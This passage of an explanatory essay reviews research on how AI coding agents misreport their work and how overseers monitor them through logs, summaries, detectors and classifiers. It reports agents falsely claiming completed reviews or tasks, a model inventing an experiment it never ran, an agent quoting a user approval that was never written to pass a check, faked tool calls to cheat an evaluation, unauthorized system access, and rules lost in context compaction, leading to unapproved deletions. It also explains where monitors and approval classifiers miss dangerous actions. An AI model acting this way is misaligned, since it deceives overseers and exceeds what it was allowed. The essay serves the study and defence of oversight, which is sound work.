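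These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues scattered the evidence across many files partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler folders, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The touch rule, however, favours the agents. In 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57 percent of their lines, and the test counted that run as complete.

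### Delegating the reading to subagents

A natural remedy is to split the reading among several agents. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring them to use subagents in half of the runs and forbidding it in the other half:

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
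| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Engineers still benefit, because they receive a third fewer misleading briefs and a better list of defects. But when a delegated review has a gap, the brief almost never mentions it. One possible reason is that an agent that delegates becomes an overseer itself and may see only what its subagents report. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

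### Unfaithful reports in real development work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the study started with cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

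They compared each claim with the log of what the agent had done. A claim is unfaithful if the log contradicts it or if it goes further than the log supports. A later test counts as evidence only if it concerns the same version of the software under the same conditions, since someone may have changed the code in between. Two of the authors independently sorted 339 claims into four categories, and some claims fall into more than one:

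| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of a silence without ruling out others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned an older version |

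Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then sent the changes to the wrong place. Another agent, asked to repair a database with missing tables, added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code created no tables, because it skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The developer found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Real edits and passing tests are therefore weak evidence that the rest of a report is true.

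Developers had noticed all of these problems, so the cases can't show how common such claims are. To measure this, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent), and 100 of those had two or more. The developers in SWE-chat had opted into logging, so they may not be typical, and sessions they abandoned may be missing.

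After a developer challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures exclude the time developers spent reading and thinking. The study also doesn't measure the damage from false claims that nobody challenged. That damage may be greater, because developers and other agents go on to build on those claims.

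### A detector that reads the report with the log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log of the preceding work. Their four categories guide what it looks for. They compared it with the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The published error rates correspond to these counts for 2,356 claims:

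| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector scored 93.06 percent on macro-F1, compared with 80.42 percent for the simple request. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of problems found, and macro-F1 averages the scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector raised about one false alarm for every ten reports. One false alarm flagged that nobody had confirmed that a file existed, although a successful installation normally creates that file.

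Both methods had access to the log, so the comparison doesn't show how much the log helped. But some of the false claims can't be detected from their wording alone. One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", while the code it saved loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, so the figures may be somewhat too favourable. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that automated reviewers that see only a finished submission miss some exploits, and that they missed more when the agents received detailed feedback.

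### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues compare an agent's statements with the tool output it had received, and Yang and colleagues compare statements with the log of the work, so neither study has to assume that an agent meant to deceive. An engineer who relies on a false report of a backup will lose the same data whether the agent forgot, guessed or lied. The cause does matter to a developer trying to fix the problem, and there are three main candidates.

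Carelessness is one reason an agent's report can differ from what it did. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line. It had apparently recognized a familiar argument and described the version it expected.

If agents merely lost track of their work, they should sometimes report less than they did. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found no sign of this. The record contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This is only weak evidence against random slips, because the sample is small and a report that claims less is harder to contradict. OverclaimBench can't settle the question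 either. Its judge never examined the briefs from runs that touched every file, so it would have missed an agent that read everything and reported reading half.

A second explanation is that training rewards apparent success, as in the theory of raters who see only an edited log. Smyth and colleagues add that such raters may score an honest admission of incomplete work lower than a false claim of completion. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have rewarded doing the work over only claiming to have done it, and the difference would have appeared only when the work became tedious.

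OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. It responded by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews misled the reader. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because training a model to report that a task is impossible may not teach it to report that it skipped a boring one.

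The third explanation, deliberate concealment, requires an agent to know that its claim is false and to make it in order to influence the reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains some evidence of such knowledge. An early version of the model wrote that one strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code in that session. Anthropic used a second AI system to translate the model's internal activity into text, and the translation described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

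If the translation is accurate, this was not an honest mistake. But the translation could be wrong, and most transcripts in the set this one came from had already been flagged as concerning. Even if the agent knew its claim was false, that doesn't show it planned to mislead anyone, because training that rewards apparent success could produce a model that knowingly makes things up. An agent can therefore conceal what it did and also be the product of flawed training.

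Three experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could tell half of the agents that software will compare their reports with the log. A careless agent might then read more files, while an agent that had been hiding gaps could read as few as before and admit it. Developers could also train two copies of a model, one with a grader that sees only the report and one with a grader that also sees the log. If rewards for appearance are the cause, the second copy should make fewer false claims. Smyth and colleagues leave the test of whether training pressure causes overclaiming to future work. Researchers could also vary the penalty for admitting a gap, since a strategic agent should make false claims more often as the penalty rises.

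### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic looks for training episodes in which a model's final account of its work contradicts what it did. On tasks shared by its recent models, it flagged 0.18 percent of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 also falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier models did.

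The 0.18 percent figure is far below the rates in OverclaimBench, but the two measure different things. Anthropic counts all episodes, including those in which the model finished the work and had no gap to hide, and its classifier flags only clear contradictions. OverclaimBench also counts omissions, which can mislead without any false statement. Such omissions can be common. In Anthropic's own tests, when the solution to a coding task had been left in the project files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user in 70.1 percent of cases.

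Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found that Fable 5.1 passed an approval check by quoting an approval the user had never written. The check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Anthropic lists this among behaviours it saw in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. Even so, an approval, like a backup confirmation, has to reach the check directly and not through the agent.

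OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6-sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, including false reports. OpenAI also says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that Astra's test results are less informative because models can tell when they are being tested. Several specific misbehaviours fell from a high rate to about zero between the two models, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, was not encouraged by this. A model can reach zero on a known test either by behaving better in general or by avoiding only what that test measures.

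### What the log can settle

Researchers could catch these falsehoods because the logs had been kept alongside the agents' final reports. Claims about which files an agent opened are the easiest to check. The software that runs the agent's tools can compare the list of files with the tool output and add a line to the brief, such as "175 of 221 files opened". The line is short and requires no judgment, and the agent doesn't write it. Even without such software, an engineer who looked up ten randomly chosen files in the log would have about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one that Claude Opus 5 hadn't opened, despite its claim to have read all 221 modules.

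Other claims are harder to check. The model that corrected the faulty proof in its own retelling had received the file, so a count of opened files wouldn't have revealed the problem. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 challenged claims because the logs didn't establish the state of the work at the time. *AgentSWE* likewise notes that a log entry marking an action as completed doesn't prove that the files ended up in the right state.

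Agents may also tamper with the log if they expect someone to read it. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. So a count of opened files must come from a record that the agent cannot edit.

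## What automatic summaries lose and what the original record restores

A log that the agent can't edit helps an engineer only if somebody reads it, and nobody will read all of a log that grows by 200,000 words a day. AI companies therefore use language models to summarize the records. Anthropic uses model-written summaries to help its staff find misuse, and its reviewers can still open the originals. Agents also summarize their own history when it grows too long, and then normally work from the summary alone.

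### Summaries for a human reviewer

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing software or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't tell the difference, because it only shows up over many requests. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's answer in 2025:

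1. A language model reduces each interaction (a request and Claude's response) from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user is doing. The report cites representative interactions.
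3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions tell it to flag obvious harm even if the definitions don't mention it. In this way it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

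The random sample matters because the model picks its citations to support its own report. A reviewer who opened only those citations would be judging the report using only evidence the model had selected.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 percent complete enough to do so.

How much the other 2 percent matters depends on the kind of misuse. A user with 200 interactions would have four incomplete summaries on average. If the user runs a click farm, this makes little difference, because the other 196 summaries describe the same clicking. But if the user does one harmful thing among 199 harmless ones, detecting it depends on whether the summary of that interaction includes it, and then on whether the second model mentions it when combining the 200 summaries into one report.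 Sumers and colleagues say the quality of these reports is harder to measure, and they found the reports highly reliable in practice but give no figure.

The review procedure is also better at exposing false alarms than omissions. Reviewers open the originals only when a report looks suspicious, so they miss harm that the summaries leave out. Reading random interactions from users whose reports look harmless would show how often this happens. Sumers and colleagues object in general to human review of unflagged traffic, because it raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services.

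*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a different problem, recognizing a single harmful task from an agent's actions. The agents worked on tasks such as disabling a firewall while a second model monitored them. Single commands are often ambiguous. Copying photographs to another folder, for example, could be a backup or preparation for a theft. The monitors' average accuracy was 77 percent. Summarizing the steps before judging them as a whole improved detection by up to 13 percent, with the larger gain for the newer of two monitors. Tian and colleagues still consider such monitoring unreliable. Their measure counts only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The models they used are also well behind those of late 2026.

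### Summaries that replace an agent's memory

When an agent's history nearly fills the model's context window, the software running the agent usually has a model summarize the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called context compaction.

The full history often stays on disk, but rereading it takes time and money. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a fresh 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13. Writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. An agent that did this for every question would be far too slow, so each new summary builds on the previous one.

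A summary can also drop the overseer's instructions from the history, as happened when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar case, telling an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. At 100,000 tokens the software compacted the history, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

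The agent broke the rule in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped it, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Losing the rule therefore explains most of the violations, but not all. When the experimenters repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, and a stronger model might more reliably follow a rule in its context.

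Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the user asked for something that the rule forbade. Software checked the agent's command for the forbidden effect, so these results don't depend on a model's judgment:

| What the agent had in front of it | Sessions in which it broke the rule |
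|---|---|
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of that history | 30% |
| A history in which nobody had stated a rule | 47% |
| A summary, plus the rule word for word | 0% |

Chen then had a model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38 percent of the 315 where it was missing. These counts cover five of the models and include sessions in which a simulated attacker had interfered with the summary. When three judges rechecked 81 sessions, the rates were nearly the same, at 0 and 40 percent.

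Another experiment makes it unlikely that the length of the history caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke a rule when it had the uncompressed history. With a summary that left out the rule, it broke the rule 60 percent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

The model that writes the summary also matters. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. An engineer who has tested an agent should therefore test it again if the company switches to a cheaper model for the summaries.

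Compaction did the most damage to rules that only the company could have supplied, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms rose by only 6. The difference arises because models often follow general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, even without being told to. So the engineer's agent may still hesitate to drop a production database after compaction removes her instructions, but it has no similar reason to avoid the tables beginning with "tmp", which belong to another team.

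Shorter and more frequent summaries made the problem worse. When Chen cut the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent. After four rounds of compaction, agents broke the rule in 78 percent of sessions.

### Why benchmark scores hardly move

A company that judges its compaction software by how well agents finish their tasks may not notice what the summaries lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks of long tasks and varied how soon compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. Neither its scores nor those of Claude Opus 4.6 changed measurably. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored lower with early compaction on one benchmark,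 which involved replicating research papers. Its score was 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

Another of the benchmarks asks the agent to rebuild a program from scratch, and its prompt gives three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summary asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

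An agent's scores can stay level after compaction even when its rules disappear, because its progress is saved in files it can read again, while the rules were only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. They could not show that losing the rules led to cheating, because in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

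They found the same pattern in 44 real sessions from the SWE-chat collection. From these they extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction occurred. The next summary lost 19 percent of them overall, but the rate depended on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
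| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't change a certain file | 36.8% |

Each summary thus has about a one in three chance of dropping a user's prohibition. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept far fewer instructions, only 17 percent on average. They mostly tested open-weight models and inserted each instruction once, at the start of 100,000 tokens of other material, whereas in real sessions an instruction usually relates to the surrounding work. Neither rate necessarily applies to a particular agent, but a company can measure its own agent's rate by comparing the summaries with the messages they summarize.

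In Salle and colleagues' experiments, saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it did not raise scores. It may not help agents follow rules much either, since an agent that has forgotten a prohibition has no reason to look for it.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The remedy is to stop summarizing the rules. In Chen's version, called pinning, the software stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of the history length at which compaction typically begins. Pinning brought violations back to zero for all seven models. In a separate test on three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99 percent of the actions that the rules allowed.

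A company that sets up its own agent can get the same protection by putting the rule in the system message, the fixed instructions that the software normally doesn't compact. Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. But users also add rules as they go along, and those have to be identified. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a running list of constraints, which retained over 90 percent of them. On test questions with two possible answers, agents chose the one that respected the user's constraint about 54 percent of the time after ordinary compaction, barely better than guessing, and at least 93 percent of the time with the list.

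Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated, so it can't preserve a preference that the engineer has shown only through her corrections. The model can also disobey a pinned rule. When Chen added a message falsely claiming that the operator had withdrawn the rule, agents broke the rule in 17 percent of sessions. The rate was 10 percent when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it. Irreversible commands therefore still need a permission system.

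### How short a summary can be

Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a game. A summarizer sees the whole history and writes a message of limited length without knowing what question will be asked. A reader must then answer the question from the message alone. They prove that the shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message in one-way communication, a problem computer scientists have studied for decades. In that problem, Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice can send Bob only one message, without knowing his question. Known results about one-way communication therefore apply to compaction.

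Suppose the database agent has worked out which of the 1,024 tables contain customer data. If the engineer will only ever ask how many there are, 11 bits are enough. If she may ask about any one table, and any combination of tables could contain customer data, the summary needs 1,024 bits, one for each table, to be right every time. Some compaction software can only keep or delete parts of the original text. It would have to keep the name of every relevant table, at ten bits each, and might need 10,240 bits. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this gap exists for databases of any size, and that it is a factor equal to the number of bits in a table name.

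Their example is an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses. Later, the user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to preserve exactly which ones the project uses. That takes about as much space as listing their names.

Deployed summarizers can fall well short of what is possible. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a history containing 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a given item was in the history. Answers based on its summary were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size as the summary. Using a control experiment, the researchers traced the service's errors to information lost in compaction.

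The theory helps separate the losses a company has to accept from those it can avoid. A long list takes up space however it is worded, so the agent should write it to a file. A one-sentence rule takes up almost no space, so when it disappears from a summary, the length limit is rarely the cause.

The theorem covers one compaction at a time and assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary. A good reviewer breaks that assumption by reading the summary and then asking about whatever seems to be missing. Unlike Bob, she can also open the original.

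### How many originals to open

If a share p of summaries is bad and the engineer compares n randomly chosen ones with the originals, her chance of finding at least one bad summary is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

This assumes that there are many more summaries than checks and that she recognizes a bad one when she sees it.

| Share of bad summaries | Chance that 50 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
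|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share of bad summaries. If she overlooks one bad summary in five, the number of checks rises from 299 to 373.

Fifty checks without a problem are weak evidence that the summaries are reliable. If 1 percent of summaries were bad, fifty checks would still find none about 60 percent of the time. After 299 clean checks, a reviewer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but nearly 100 of 10,000 summaries could still be bad. Spot checks help estimate how common a problem is, but they don't remove it and are of little use against a single catastrophic case.

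Important cases can be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic identified three of the incidents by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts, which it had found with the help of an AI search. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that Anthropic noticed while gathering material for METR.

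It then expanded the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A reviewer checking transcripts at random would have to open about 254 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of four transcripts.

The full scan was practical because internet access leaves traces that simple software can recognize. The first stage would have missed an incident without such traces, and Claude would never have reviewed it. The earlier review missed the fourth incident because its transcript wasn't among the 141,000 checked.

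### What counts as a penalty for an agent

Checks can also prevent false reports if the reporter expects them. Let q be the chance of being caught, F the penalty and G the gain from a false report. Lying doesn't pay if

q · F > G

If the engineer checks one report in fifty and always recognizes a false one, the penalty F has to be more than 50 times the gain. For a human contractor, F might be a fine or the loss of the job. It is less obvious what F would be for an AI agent, which has no salary and may not remember the last task.

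During training, F can be a deduction from the agent's reward. Training makes behavior that loses reward less frequent, even if the agent doesn't know about the deduction. A developer could use a detector such as FaithDetector, which caught 87 percent of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2 percent of faithful ones. Since honest claims are sometimes penalized too, the difference between these two rates replaces q. The deduction then has to be about 1.2 times the reward for a false claim if the developer checks every claim, and about 24 times that reward if the developer checks one in twenty.

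But the deduction applies only when the detector catches the agent, so the agent may learn to evade the detector, as Yang and colleagues warn. Using a separate method to compare some reports with the raw record would show whether this has happened, as long as the results are kept out of training.

Once the agent is at work, the engineer can take away its permissions or replace it. That prospect deters only an agent that knows about the checks and has aims beyond the current task. It doesn't change how a careless agent behaves, but taking away permissions still limits the harm either kind of agent can do. The company can also make the agent's developer pay, through a refund or a lost contract. The developer remembers the loss and can change how it trains the next model.

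### What the public version left out

The public also depends on summaries when it judges AI companies. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models. Anthropic redacted parts of the report before publishing it.

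For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) read the internal version. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have corrected for this. A company may have a good reason to withhold such examples, since they could show an attacker where the monitoring fails, but withholding them also makes the monitoring look stronger than it is.

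METR's reviewers themselves worked from a summary. They based their review solely on the internal report that Anthropic wrote, and had no logs to compare it with. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions.

METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. It received extensive non-public data in addition to the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

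## How much of an agent's record a reviewing model should see

Anthropic shows the model that reviews its coding agent, Claude Code, only part of the agent's record, although a model can read far more of a log than an engineer can. With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before each command or file change. In "auto mode", a classifier, which is itself a language model, approves or blocks actions instead. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees only what the user wrote and the commands the agent issued. Software first removes the agent's own messages, its descriptions of its commands, and everything its tools returned.

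### Judging commands without the agent's explanation

Anthropic removes the agent's words so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the target certainly belonged to the agent.

Tool outputs pose a different risk, because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier that approves actions doesn't see the file and doesn't need to, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere. A separate program, which can't approve actions, scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds a likely attack.

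A classifier can learn a lot from the agent's commands alone. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents are part of an earlier command, so the classifier can judge what the script will do. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The request and the command were enough to show the mismatch.

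Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, where people can review the changes through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier.

### The two-stage check

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step, and can overturn the decision.

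Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions, on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage thus lets through about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the first stage blocked, but also about 11 percent of the overreaching actions it blocked. This tradeoff may be worthwhile because auto mode calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At these rates, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both.

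The 17 percent figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A longer excerpt from the log would not obviously fix this, since the classifier already had the user's words.

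When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can look for a safer way or try the same thing in another form. If each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier sees the earlier ones in the list of commands.

### When the agent becomes the user

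Subagents complicate the rule that the user's messages show what the user wants. Suppose an engineer asks for a list of unused tables, and the agent tells a subagent to delete them. In the subagent's record, the agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally appears, so the deletion looks authorized.

Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates the work. At that point, the classifier still has the engineer's request, and the record shows that the agent itself chose the instruction to the subagent. The classifier can refuse the delegation.

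The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. This time the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, but it can only attach a warning to the results. The subagent has already acted, though its riskier actions had to pass the same classifier first.

### More text made the classifier worse

When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. When it saw only the commands, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than with any other view, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

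Anthropic's classifier did worse with more text, although an ideal reader could have ignored whatever didn't help. Anthropic suggests two reasons: a short transcript is easier to read, and it leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. If length is the problem, a more capable classifier might cope with the full record, but if persuasion is the problem, the agent's messages should be left out even when they are short. Anthropic's comparison can't separate the two because it added the agent's messages and the tool outputs together. One way to test the effect of length alone would be to add the same amount of irrelevant text.

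### Where a value came from

Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. The agent may have searched and found that this was the user's only job. It may instead have picked the job with the most similar name, as one agent at Anthropic did, or made up the ID. The classifier sees the same text in all three cases, so it has to treat them alike. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool outputs from the classifier protects it from instructions hidden in them.

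The engineer's database raises the same problem. She asks the agent to delete expired logs, and it issues a command to delete a table called "tmp_0417". The output of an earlier query shows whether that table contains expired logs, but the classifier can't see that output. Showing the classifier all the tool outputs would solve this, but would also expose it to any hostile text they contain. Trusted software could instead look up the table's contents and expiry date and give the classifier only those facts.

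Anthropic has since made changes of this kind, described in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Before the agent uploads code, the classifier now gets information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier gets the current state of the project's files, including what the command would discard.

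Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, helped find the gaps by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings and new rules on handling data. In a second test, on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Because the facts and the rules changed together, the results don't show how much the facts alone contributed.

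Other results from August 2026 are harder to interpret:

- Auto mode blocked 89 percent of 1,053 dangerous commands in a trial where it did far better than human approvers.
- Anthropic compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.
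- None of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for the classifier to prevent.

The miss rates of 17 percent for real overreach, 11 percent for planted commands and 7 percent for artificial attacks also aren't a trend, because they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

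### What a model's reasoning adds

The evidence from auto mode favours showing the reviewing model less of the record, but other experiments favour showing it more. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read this reasoning with monitors that see only a model's actions and final answers.

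OpenAI used 13 evaluations of three kinds. The first kind changed the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. The second kind used problems with only a few possible solutions and tested whether the monitor could work out which steps the model had taken. The third kind tested whether the monitor could predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

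In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that didn't. One clear exception was a test for flattery, in which the reasoning revealed very little. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* reports an earlier OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, was very effective at catching a reasoning model that cheated.

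OpenAI also asked its models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The reasoning a model wrote before replying helped a monitor more than the reply alone. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but disclose more in their reasoning. Because the model and the question were the same in both cases, the difference comes from the kind of text the monitor read.

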